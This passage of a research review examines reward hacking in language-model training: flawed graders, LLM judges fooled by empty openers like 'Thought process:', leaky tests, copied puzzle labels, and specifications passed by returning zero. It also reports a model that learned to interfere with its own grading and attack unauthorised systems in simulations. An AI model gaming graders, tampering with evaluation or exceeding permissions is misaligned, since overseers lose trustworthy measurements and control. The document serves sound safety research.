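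Some false negatives also reduced the accuracy reached within the 500 steps. When the rule rejected correct answers that lacked a displayed formula, OLMo finished 8.9 points below the run with the correct grader. Egashira and colleagues classify false negatives of this kind as delays, and a longer run might have closed the gap.

Two flaws in the same grader can interact. When the English rule took priority over the "Certainly" rule, Qwen was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and had no occasion to write "Certainly". OLMo collapsed completely under the same pair of rules. Knowing how each flaw behaved alone would not have been enough to predict both results.

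### Conditional advantage

"Certainly" and "python" differ in how they relate to correct arithmetic, and Egashira and colleagues measure this relation with the conditional advantage. They grade a sample of answers correctly, calculate each answer's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger. If $S_t$ is the set of answers containing trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of answer $y$ under a correct grader, then

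$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the other answers to the same task. The calculation does not use the flawed grader.

Take two report-writing tasks with four reports each. In the sales task one report is correct, so it has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58. In the hospital task three are correct, with +0.58 each, and the wrong one has −1.73. Suppose the source line appears in the correct sales report, in one wrong sales report and in one correct hospital report. Its conditional advantage is

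$$\frac{1.73 - 0.58 + 0.58}{3} \approx +0.58$$

Now suppose the word "roughly" appears in two wrong sales reports and in the wrong hospital report. Its conditional advantage is

$$\frac{-0.58 - 0.58 - 1.73}{3} \approx -0.96$$

A faulty clause could give full marks for including a source line, which would favour reports that are already better than average, or for using the word "roughly", which would favour the worst ones.

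To test whether the measure predicts the outcome, the researchers sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model and listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained a separate model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about as many with a negative one. In each run, the grader accepted any answer that contained the chosen phrase. The paper describes four of these phrases in detail.

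| Phrase rewarded | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Use the phrase at each addition, with correct working |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Use the phrase in otherwise correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Work correctly without the phrase |
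| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeat the prompt and never give an answer |

Common phrases generally led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Less common phrases with a positive conditional advantage also led to a plateau, because training towards correct answers made them more frequent. Less common phrases with a negative conditional advantage gradually disappeared and did no harm. The two phrases in the last rows of the table have nearly the same conditional advantage but ended 87 points apart, which shows how much the starting frequency matters.

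Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy follows the product of frequency and conditional advantage. The four examples don't fit this well. "Let me verify" has a small negative product and did almost no damage, while "add the first" has a small positive one and reduced the model's accuracy by about a fifth. Treating frequency and conditional advantage separately describes these runs better. Gupta and Joshi also say that the trigger that fired half the time failed because its conditional advantage was too low. But conditional advantage doesn't depend on how often the flaw fires, and the same trigger caused a collapse when it fired every time. The lower payoff seems a better explanation.

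The result for "let me verify" is harder to reconcile with the earlier calculation on the source line, in which any feature that guarantees the reward should spread. Part of the reason may be that training ends before an initially uncommon phrase can spread, since the phrase adds only 0.1 to the average reward once 90% of ordinary answers are correct. The calculation also treats the trigger as separate from the rest of the answer. In a real model, a phrase is part of a way of writing, and if that way of writing usually leads to a wrong total, training will discourage it in every group, including those where the phrase doesn't appear.

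The model had plenty of chances to learn even an "uncommon" phrase, since one that occurs in 5.9% of answers appears about 15 times in every step of 256 answers. The runs don't show what happens with a trigger that appears once in 10,000 answers. They were also short. Each was planned for 300 steps, but 18 reached a four-hour time limit first, and the shortest stopped at 186.

### When the grader is a language model

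Someone chose the trigger in all of these runs, but when a language model does the grading, training can also find a trigger that nobody planted. Such a flaw can affect every task without a pipeline copying it into them, because the same model grades them all.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which a model learned to fool its judge. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer and output yes or no. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only an opening phrase, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge kept accepting it. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

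Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten such empty answers, using five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" as correct for 67.0% to 90.9% of the questions, depending on the set. Some other judges accepted a colon or a single blank space. The false positive rate, averaged over all answers and sets, was 80.6% for Llama3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for GPT-o1. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

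The instructions told the general-purpose judges to reject any solution that was unclear or incomplete, so the wording of the grading prompt did not cause the errors. Zhao and colleagues also asked judges to reason before deciding and took a majority vote over five verdicts, though one judge can make the same mistake in all five. The average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

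Developers who chose a judge by its accuracy on normal answers would have picked the one that was easier to fool. The larger Qwen judge agreed with people slightly more often than the smaller one on those answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it was about five times as likely to accept an empty answer.

In the calculation for a flaw that fires only some of the time, the opening phrase has $c_1 = 0$ and $f$ between about 0.67 and 0.91, so it earns more reward than honest work until the model solves most of the questions. Its conditional advantage is also as low as it can be in any group with at least one correct answer. The runs with three-word phrases suggest that such a trigger should spread only if it is common when training starts, and answers that are only an opening phrase are surely rare then. But longer answers commonly begin with these phrases,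 so the model may only have had to learn to stop early, which is a much smaller step than learning a new way to write.

*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gap between accuracy and robustness in fine-tuned graders. Rule-based checkers for mathematics were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they missed 14% of correct answers on average, and more when a stronger model wrote the answers. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which a language model rechecks every answer that the rules reject. On a fixed set of answers, the hybrid found about 3 percentage points more of the correct ones, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were still right.

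They then used different versions of the hybrid to train Qwen2.5-7B. With some language models as the second grader, final accuracy was more than 3 points higher on average than with the rules alone. One grader was a small model that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned for grading. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%. In training, however, it was easier to exploit than the off-the-shelf models. According to Gupta and Joshi, the reward it gave diverged from the reward given with GPT-4o's help at around step 450.

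Huang and colleagues then tested graders on answers built to deceive them, such as empty characters and garbled text. Gupta and Joshi report that these patterns fooled graders that write out their judgement up to 77.9% of the time. Graders that only output a classification were more robust. Fine-tuning did not always make a grader harder to fool, and sometimes made it easier. This may be because the normal answers used for fine-tuning include nothing like an empty one, while a model in training will eventually produce whatever earns the reward.

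The hybrid's design may also have concentrated the problem. The language model grades only answers the rules have rejected. Most of these are wrong, and the only possible mistake on a wrong answer is a false positive. If the model accepts a certain kind of garbled text, it will do so in every task where the rules find no match.

### Judges with a planted preference

The start of exploitation is hard to pinpoint when a judge has many preferences and the true quality of an answer is unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known preference to the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge looked for a single feature and added 0.5 to the score when it found that feature. The features were certain words, a rigid three-part format, a warm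 closing phrase, and the model's praise for its own answer.

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B with each of four preferences on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one about health questions, for eight settings in total. Exploitation counted as having started when the biased score exceeded the clean one by a set margin on average and the preferred feature appeared in a set share of the top-scoring answers. The reported starting step is the one that came up most often across twelve combinations of these thresholds.

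Exploitation started between steps 68 and 478 in six of the settings and never started in the other two. To explain this variation, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of the successes and 32% of the failures had the feature, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio would be 0.53. Like conditional advantage, the ratio measures whether the feature tends to accompany success. The table also gives each trained model's score on a benchmark close to its training tasks.

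| Tasks | Feature rewarded | Step at which exploitation started | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Warm tone | Never | – | – |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
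| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | Three-part format | Never | – | – |

The models began exploiting features that correlated with good answers early in training, but exploited self-praise, which correlated with poor answers, only later. Self-praise also did the most damage in both sets of tasks, leaving the models well below their scores before training, which were 31.7 for instructions and 42.8 for health. Similarly, in the experiments with sums, triggers that correlated with wrong answers spread more slowly but did more damage once they spread. These results come from only six settings, though, and Gupta and Joshi count this study among those that rest on a single seed or a single pairing of model and judge.

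The late start also weakens one conclusion from the three-word phrases. Those runs lasted at most 300 steps, and a phrase that had faded by then counted as harmless. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at step 300, they would have concluded that self-praise was harmless too. The difference between the two reward schemes may matter, though. The reward for an answer to a sum is at most 1, so the trigger adds nothing to a correct answer. The planted bonus is added to the quality score, so it still raises the reward however good the answers become, and training can keep pushing the model towards it.

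How fast a feature spreads after the model discovers it depends on how reliably the model can produce it. In every setting except the three-part format, use of the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after discovery. When the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each of the six features, it managed the three-part format in 66% of attempts and the others in 95% to 100%. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made almost no difference to how quickly the format spread.

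### Why repetition is not enough

A flaw can be present in every task and still have no effect. The clearest case is Egashira and colleagues' instruction-trained model. The "python" rule that had ruined the other two models also graded all of this model's sums, but the model never wrote "python" during training. The rule therefore never caused a grading error, and accuracy rose as it would have with a correct grader, even though a count of flawed graders would have given a rate of 100%.

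Some triggers are possible for a model to produce but hard to produce reliably. In one set of runs, the grader accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. Most ranges only slowed training, and the share of wrong answers that earned a reward stayed below 30%. Wide ranges did more harm, as did ranges around 300 tokens, about the length that answers reach with a correct grader. The two preferences that Qwen3-4B never exploited may be similar cases. Wang and colleagues suspect that warm closing phrases are rare in answers to formal instructions and that a three-part format is rare in answers to health questions, and that the model might have found them with much longer training.

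The trigger must also earn more reward than the alternative. "python" lost its advantage when it earned the reward only half the time, because correct arithmetic then earned more. Repeating the flaw lets every task reinforce the same habit, but only if the model already produces the trigger sometimes and earns more reward from it than from correct work.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to generated tasks. Most of the controlled runs used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the most detailed ones involve nothing harder than adding decimals. A more capable model could find triggers that a small one never produces, but it would also have less to gain from them on tasks it can already do. Most of the flaws were planted, and each had one simple trigger, whereas a real grader may have several that depend on both the task and the answer. Calculating conditional advantage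 requires a correct grader, so in practice a developer could only estimate it from a sample that people had checked.

In one respect, planted words probably make exploitation look harder than it would be in a generated pool. "Certainly" and "python" have nothing to do with adding numbers, so the model has to hit on them by chance. A source line, by contrast, would appear in many reports from the first step of training, because the prompt asks for one. Judging by the runs with common phrases, accuracy should level off if the careful reports are the ones that name their source, and collapse if the model names a source instead of checking its figures.

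## Training on graders with errors of their own

A planted word has the same effect in every task, whereas the errors in a real test suite come from many separate oversights. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured what happens when a model trains on such errors. The experiment uses MBPP, the set of short Python problems, which has about three tests per problem. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per problem, and many programs that pass the original tests fail these.

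### Weak tests and strong tests

In an audit of coding tasks, Rajan had called a controlled training comparison the natural next step. Zhang trained two sets of models that differed only in their grader. Both sets started from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, and trained on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds per set and answers sampled in groups of eight. One grader ran the original tests, and the other ran only the extra tests from MBPP+. Zhang then tested every model on 292 other problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and scored the answers with the extra tests.

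Zhang published the criteria for the main comparison before seeing the results. The weak tests would count as harmless on average if the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 percentage points or more on the held-out problems, and if the share of wrongly rewarded answers didn't rise during training. Both conditions held. After 400 steps, the models trained with the strong tests were ahead by 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. Answers that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of the rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise.

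The training reward, however, was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests. They accepted about 58.8% of all answers, made up of 50.0% that also passed the extra tests and 8.8% that did not. The strong tests accepted 50.4%. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have preferred the models trained with the weak grader, although they were no better at programming.

The result fits the theory for errors that depend only on correctness. Assuming MBPP+ is the true grader, the original tests accepted about 18% of wrong answers and rejected very few right ones, so $J$ is roughly 0.8. At that value, Rad and colleagues predict somewhat slower learning but no reversal.

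However, the upper bound of 0.75 points is weak reassurance because the models learned little from either grader. They gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, and the preregistered margin of 1.5 points would be about three quarters of it. The models also received little training. Judging by Zhang's totals, the grader scored 16 answers per step, so each problem came up only about three times in a run. Egashira and colleagues used 256 answers per step in their experiments with sums.

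Zhang also ran 800-step versions with two other small models, using three seeds for each grader, and again the wrongly rewarded answers didn't become more common. The test was fairly sensitive for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, but for Llama-3.2-1B it had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. The longer runs used the same 250 problems, so they provide little evidence about a larger or more varied pool.

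### Finding the leaks before training

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each problem from the model and ran the original tests and the extra tests on them. A problem's leakiness is the fraction of answers that fail the extra tests, among those that pass the original tests. If 12 of the 16 answers pass the original tests and three of those 12 fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 3/12 = 0.25.

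The audit predicted fairly accurately which problems would produce wrong rewards. Across 216 problems, the rank correlation between leakiness and the share of wrongly rewarded answers during training was 0.80 (1 would mean identical rankings), and 0.79 after adjusting for problem difficulty. On the 77 problems the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded answers failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

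Zhang preregistered the design again and repeated all of it with the two other models. The middle column below gives the difference between leaky and clean problems in the share of rewarded answers that failed the extra tests. The last column shows how many of these answers were found to contain real bugs on closer inspection.

| Model | Rank correlation | Leaky minus clean problems | Confirmed as real bugs |
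|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 62.8% |

Sixteen samples are too few to find small leaks. If 5% of the passing answers to a problem are wrong and 14 samples pass, there is a 49% chance that all 14 are right and the problem looks clean. Answers collected during training later revealed leaks in 74 problems that the first audit had rated clean. The audit also can't rate a problem that the untrained model never solves.

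The most important requirement is a second, stricter grader. MBPP has one because another project built it. A pipeline that expands a specification into thousands of new tasks usually has only the graders it wrote for them. If it wrote a second set from the same specification, both sets could contain the same mistake.

### What the leaked reward paid for

A correct answer can fail the extra tests because those tests have errors too. For one problem, about runs of capital letters, the reference solution has a bug, and 48 of the 102 extra tests have the wrong expected output. For another, some tests use decimal numbers as input although the problem allows only whole numbers. All 97 answers to that problem that appeared wrong did so because of errors in the tests.

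Zhang first planned to check a sample of the failures by hand, but the labels proved unreliable. In the second attempt, closer evidence overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. Zhang then used written rules and human decisions on individual problems to audit all 2,821 answers from the main model that seemed to have been wrongly rewarded. The audit confirmed 1,342 of them (47.57%) as real bugs, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5% because the failures cluster in a few problems. Rewarded answers with real bugs therefore made up about 4% of all answers in training, roughly half the share suggested by simply comparing the two test suites. An earlier version of the rules had given 68.84% instead of 47.57%, and each revision reduced the number of answers counted as bugs.

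The largest leak that persisted across runs was a problem about whether the brackets in an expression balance. Zhang found 55 confirmed wrong programs for it, all different. If training had taught the model one successful wrong program, copies of it should have appeared.

The number is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's appendix lists 81 wrongly rewarded answers to this problem but doesn't count 60 of them as errors, because they fail only on an empty expression, for which the problem doesn't define a correct result. That leaves 21 wrong programs, not 55. Programs with different code can also behave identically, and the wrongly rewarded answers to this problem all gave the same characteristic wrong output. Exact copies were rare across all problems, since 2,680 of the 2,821 wrongly rewarded answers were distinct programs.

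### Why the leaks did not grow

The share of wrongly rewarded answers stayed level, which is better evidence against a common trigger. Suppose a group contains four right answers, one wrong answer that the weak tests accept, and three that they reject. GRPO gives each of the five accepted answers an advantage of +0.77 and each rejected one −1.29. Since the accepted wrong answer gets the same advantage as each right one, its share of the reward on this problem tends to stay the same.

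That share would rise if other problems rewarded the same mistake. The source line, for example, earns a reward in every report, whereas a faulty way of matching brackets earns nothing in a problem about sums of squares. Zhang also searched the wrongly rewarded programs of all three models for known signs of cheating and found none.

In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted answer, every accepted answer failed the extra tests, so these groups pushed the model only towards wrong programs. They didn't become more common during training, probably because what the model learned from different problems had little in common.

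Most of the mistakes were present before training began. Zhang sampled new answers from the three untrained models for 11 persistent leaks. For nine of the leaks, averaging across the models, the wrong answers that passed the weak tests had the same characteristic output at least as often before training as after. Pooling the models' answers lowers the count to seven. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected mistakes the models already made, and that training didn't teach new ones.

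Training with weak tests might still have made the models worse at handling unusual inputs in general, which would lower their scores on other problems where the original tests are weak. On 47 such held-out problems, the main model scored 1.60 points lower after training with the weak tests. But five problems accounted for 60% of the difference, and DeepSeek-Coder scored 1.39 points higher on the corresponding problems. Any effect is too inconsistent to count as a general problem with unusual inputs that both models share.

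Replacing the weak tests removed the 8.37 points of inflation but added little skill at this scale. Repairing only part of the suite can still help, because 18 of the 250 problems accounted for about half of the wrongly rewarded answers. For some of those 18, the tests that need fixing are in MBPP+. This concentration is typical of task-specific errors. If a pipeline had copied a faulty clause into every grader, the wrongly rewarded answers would probably be spread much more evenly across problems, and repairing 18 graders would leave nearly all of the errors in place.

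### One shortcut for every logic puzzle

In other training runs, unplanned errors did spread. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The grader applies the rule to the same trains and checks whether it gives the right labels.

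A model can pass this check without finding any rule by copying the labels from the prompt, writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. The correct rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, but copying the labels works in all of them, so every puzzle can reinforce the habit.

Helff and colleagues exposed the shortcut by renaming the trains and cars and regrading the same answer. The colours and other properties stay the same, so a real rule still gives the right labels. A list of the old names fails because no train in the new version has those names.

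They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps each, one with rewards from the original grader and the other with rewards from the version with renamed trains. In the first run, the scores from both graders rose together until about step 250. The original grader's score then kept rising while the score on renamed trains levelled off, and the two ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. If an accepted answer earns all 10 points, about 35% of the model's answers were passing only because they used the names. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero.

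This comparison isolates the grader well, but it includes only one run with each version, on one kind of puzzle. Exploitation also began late, as it did with self-praise in the rubric experiments. Zhang's main runs lasted 400 steps and gave the model far fewer answers to learn from, so their flat results can't rule out a rare trigger that the model would find in a longer run.

Like a planted trigger that always fires, the list adds little reward on easy puzzles, where honest attempts usually succeed, and almost the full reward on hard ones, where they usually fail. Helff and colleagues found this pattern when they gave 1,000 puzzles to finished models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the number of answers that passed the original check but failed after renaming.

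| Model | 500 easier puzzles | 500 harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 solved half of the hardest quarter of the puzzles honestly, while GPT-5 nano solved only 3% of them, so the smaller model had much more to gain from a list. But difficulty alone doesn't make a model use the shortcut. Olmo-3 32B solved only 2% of the hardest quarter and never used it, while Olmo-3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, sometimes did.

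Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the models without such training used it. But they had to presume which methods OpenAI used to train its models, and two of the three Olmo models show that RLVR doesn't always produce the shortcut. The controlled runs are therefore stronger evidence about the cause than the comparison between finished models.

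Some of the lists were hard to recognise as lists. In one puzzle, GPT-5 listed the eastbound trains in the form of a general rule: a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on through the eastbound trains. A grader that checked only whether the answer looked like a rule would have accepted it.

### Weak specifications that accept the same program

All the logic puzzles use the same grading method, so it isn't surprising that one trick works in all of them. What happens is less obvious when each task has its own specification with its own gap. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, describes such a case.

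Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny task includes a formal specification of what the program must do, and the verifier tries to prove that the program meets it for every possible input. This check is much stricter than running a few tests, but it covers only what is in the specification, which can leave out most of what its author wanted.

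The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430, and ended at 0.539. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial reward, so these figures aren't pass rates. Even so, this increase would normally be evidence that the model had learned a lot about writing verified programs.

The training software had saved the model's answers to five held-out tasks at each evaluation, and Tan read these next. A program for one task, Cowbell Packing, should take two whole numbers and a list and return a particular number, but the specification required only that the result not be negative. The model's whole program set the result to zero, and the verifier correctly accepted it.

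Another task asked for the area of farmland that remains in a field. Its specification defined a function that computes this area, so that the verifier could compare the program's result with it. The function was visible in the prompt, and the model met the specification by calling it instead of working out the calculation itself.

In the saved answers, the code the model added soon became very short, and its answers to each task grew closer to the one it gave at the end of training. Tan interprets this as convergence on short, repeated outputs. The measurement only compares answers to the same task, so it doesn't show that the model wrote identical programs for different tasks. Still, the two habits Tan describes, returning a constant and calling a function that already contains the answer, would work in any task with the matching weakness.

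Different omissions in two specifications can act as a shared error in training. Suppose one specification omits the requirement that the result be the largest possible value, and another omits the requirement that it count every item in a list. If both require only a number that isn't negative, a program that returns zero passes both. An auditor who read the specifications one at a time might miss this connection, because the problems and the missing requirements are different.

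When a model is weak, a constant answer can also earn more reward than honest work. As with the source line, this happens if the share of tasks that accept the constant is larger than the share the model can solve honestly. Before training, Tan's model earned an average reward of only 0.022, so a constant would have earned more if slightly more than 2% of the specifications accepted it. In practice, conditions favour constant answers even more, because the prompt contains the specification. The model can learn to return a constant only where the specification is weak, and to try something else in the other tasks.

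The same comparison helps explain why Zhang's runs went differently. About half of the answers in those runs passed the extra tests, so a fixed trick would have had to work on about half of the problems to compete with honest attempts. No single trick worked that widely, since a constant rarely satisfies three tests that expect three specific outputs.

Tan's held-out tasks did not reveal the problem because they came from the same flawed pool as the training tasks. A model that has learned to return zero will also do well on new tasks that accept zero. Separate test tasks therefore protect against memorised answers, but not against exploits that work on the graders of both sets. Zhang avoided this problem by scoring the held-out problems with the stronger tests, and Helff and colleagues avoided it by renaming the trains.

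Tan tried to remove the weak specifications by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task on its difficulty, how well its specification matched the intended problem, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. The filter kept 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source, and Tan added tasks from several other sources, for a total of 1,149. In a new run on this pool, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120 and then fell to 0.097.

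The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 does not measure how much of the first result came from exploiting specifications, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the second run used a different answer format and different test tasks. The five saved tasks show that the model exploited weak specifications, but not how often it did so or how much of the original gain was real.

### Eighty hackable environments

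The published training runs mostly use small models and one kind of task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the errors the company found in its own training tasks and what a large model learned from the worst of them. The post calls these tasks "environments" because each includes the files, tools and grader that the model works with.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and put them back only after repairs. That figure includes broken and misconfigured tasks, many of which may simply have given the model nothing to learn from, so it doesn't measure how often models were exploiting graders. The audit also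 left some flawed environments in training because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

In an earlier episode, a habit spread from some tasks to others. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes when the prompt didn't. It had also learned to pile up disclaimers and caveats to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments.

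The notes to the reviewer are consistent with the earlier calculation, in which training under one wording also changes the model's behaviour under another. Without that effect, the habit would have stayed in the tasks that mentioned a reviewer. The post doesn't report how often the notes earned a reward, so we can't tell how much of the spread came from this effect and how much from graders that also rewarded the notes in other tasks.

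Anthropic then tested what happens when such flaws go unrepaired. It trained an Opus-sized model on 80 real environments that models had exploited during earlier training runs or that a quality review had found to be exploitable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores, including on graded tasks outside its training. In simulated security tests, it was willing to break the rules of the exercise, attack systems it had no permission to touch, and interfere with its own grading. Another language model simulated the results of all its actions, so no real systems were involved.

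The model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader, or where misbehaving would not have earned a higher score, so ordinary tests of its conduct could easily have missed the problem. Similarly, a test that uses only one wording of the report-writing tasks could miss a habit that appears only with the other wording.

Anthropic ran the same security simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. This makes the training on hackable environments a plausible cause. A second training run on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would better separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of further reinforcement learning. The training pool was also extreme, since Anthropic chose every environment in it for being exploitable, whereas it had flagged somewhat more than a tenth of its normal mix for problems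 of any kind.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a copied clause, because the 80 environments came from real production work and their flaws varied. No single phrase or program would have fooled all the graders. The successful exploits were alike in a more abstract way, since each time the model gained by paying more attention to what the grader would accept and less to what the task was for. If a model can learn that as a general strategy, errors with different triggers can still reinforce one another, and an audit that looks for repeated text or outputs would classify them as unrelated.

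The measurements don't establish that explanation, because they cover what the model did after training but not which environments led it to do so. The explanation also seems to require a capable model. Zhang's small models trained on dozens of leaky problems and showed no sign of a general strategy, although they had little training and no tools for tampering with a grader. In a later assessment, Anthropic repeats its warning that this kind of exploitation becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

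## Which remedies work against which error

### Running a known solution through the grader

Wu and colleagues use the replay described earlier and keep a terminal task only if its reference solution earns the full reward from the generated tests. In their experiment, each of four generation methods built 194 to 210 complete tasks to get 100 that passed this and several other checks, so about half never reached training. Training on the 100 tasks from their own method raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on a set of terminal tasks from 40.0% to 49.2%. But all four methods used the same check, so the comparison doesn't show how much the check contributed.

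In the source-line example, the replay misses both the shared error and the contradictory ones, because the reference report passes everywhere. In the March sales task with the missing row, the replay catches the error if the reference report calculates its total from the raw sales, because the grader then rejects the report. If the total comes from the script that skipped the row, it matches the grader's total and the replay misses the error.

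Attempts by independent solvers are a better test of a stored answer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of the company's first open-weight model, describes having a model solve each rewritten science question several times. If several attempts agree with one another but not with the stored answer, the stored answer is probably wrong. The company also discards questions on which a strong model does worse than a weak one. Both methods target task-specific errors, and they fail when the solvers make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer.

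Some pipelines repair broken tasks instead of discarding them. Zhang and colleagues audited 500 generated websites and found that 48.6% of the tasks on them were feasible, meaning that some sequence of actions satisfied the task's completion check. Their system looks for broken links, invalid content, contradictions between pages and missing steps, and starts by repairing the defects on which others depend. For example, if two pages give different prices for an item, it copies the price from the site's database to both. Three rounds of repair raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7% and cut the average number of defects per site from 12.4 to 4.2. The final figures were 94.8% and 3.3 defects per site.

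Simple rules that check links, data formats and similar properties achieved much less. They raised the share of feasible tasks only to 53.2%, and people completed 27.2% of the resulting tasks, compared with 36.9% of the unrepaired ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the repairs in training. A small web-browsing model trained with the full method succeeded on 58.7% of held-out tasks. Success fell to 38.5% without the component that checks feasibility, and to 42.6% without the detailed rewards for partial progress. This is good evidence that impossible tasks waste training, although the model had fewer than 10 million parameters and isn't a language model. But the feasibility check, like a reference solution, doesn't catch a completion check that accepts too much, because that error makes the task easier to satisfy and therefore look more feasible.

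Comparing a task's text with its tests can find errors that these checks miss. For example, a careful reader should notice if the prompt asks for correct figures but the grader ignores them. Reflection AI has models judge whether the visible material supports every requirement that the tests enforce, and whether an incomplete solution could pass. The judges don't see the reference solution because it might make a hidden requirement look obvious. Three separate model calls assess each criterion, and a single negative verdict removes the task.

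A reviewer also has to compare each grading clause with the original specification to find mistakes that the generator put into both the prompt and the grading clauses. For example, if both defined a report as complete once it named its source, only the original specification would still require correct figures.

### Trying to fool the grader

A permissive clause can be detected only when someone submits a wrong answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote faulty graders for arithmetic, structured requests to software tools, and short programs, and paired each with a stricter version. The test answers come from known alterations, so no one has to judge separately whether they are correct. When the faulty grader accepts an answer that the stricter one rejects, that answer identifies a missing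 check.

The three faulty graders accepted 83.2%, 86.9% and 55.7% of wrong answers. Adding checks one at a time showed which ones reduced these errors. The arithmetic grader read the first number in an answer, even if the final answer was different. Requiring a marked final answer cut its false positive rate from 83.3% to 23.3%. A check for contradictory final answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining false positives. The code grader accepted programs that only printed the expected output. Ignoring printed text cut its false positive rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests removed the rest.

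The zeros at the end partly result from the design, since Ray wrote the faults, the test answers and the stricter graders. A test of existing software is more informative. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the right value but didn't present it as a final answer in the required form. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, and both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers. The stricter checker therefore accepted 40 of the 100 answers instead of 50 only because it rejected those ten wrong ones. Ray considers the lower total a drawback, but in these cases the stricter checker rejected no correct answers, though it might with a wider range of answer formats.

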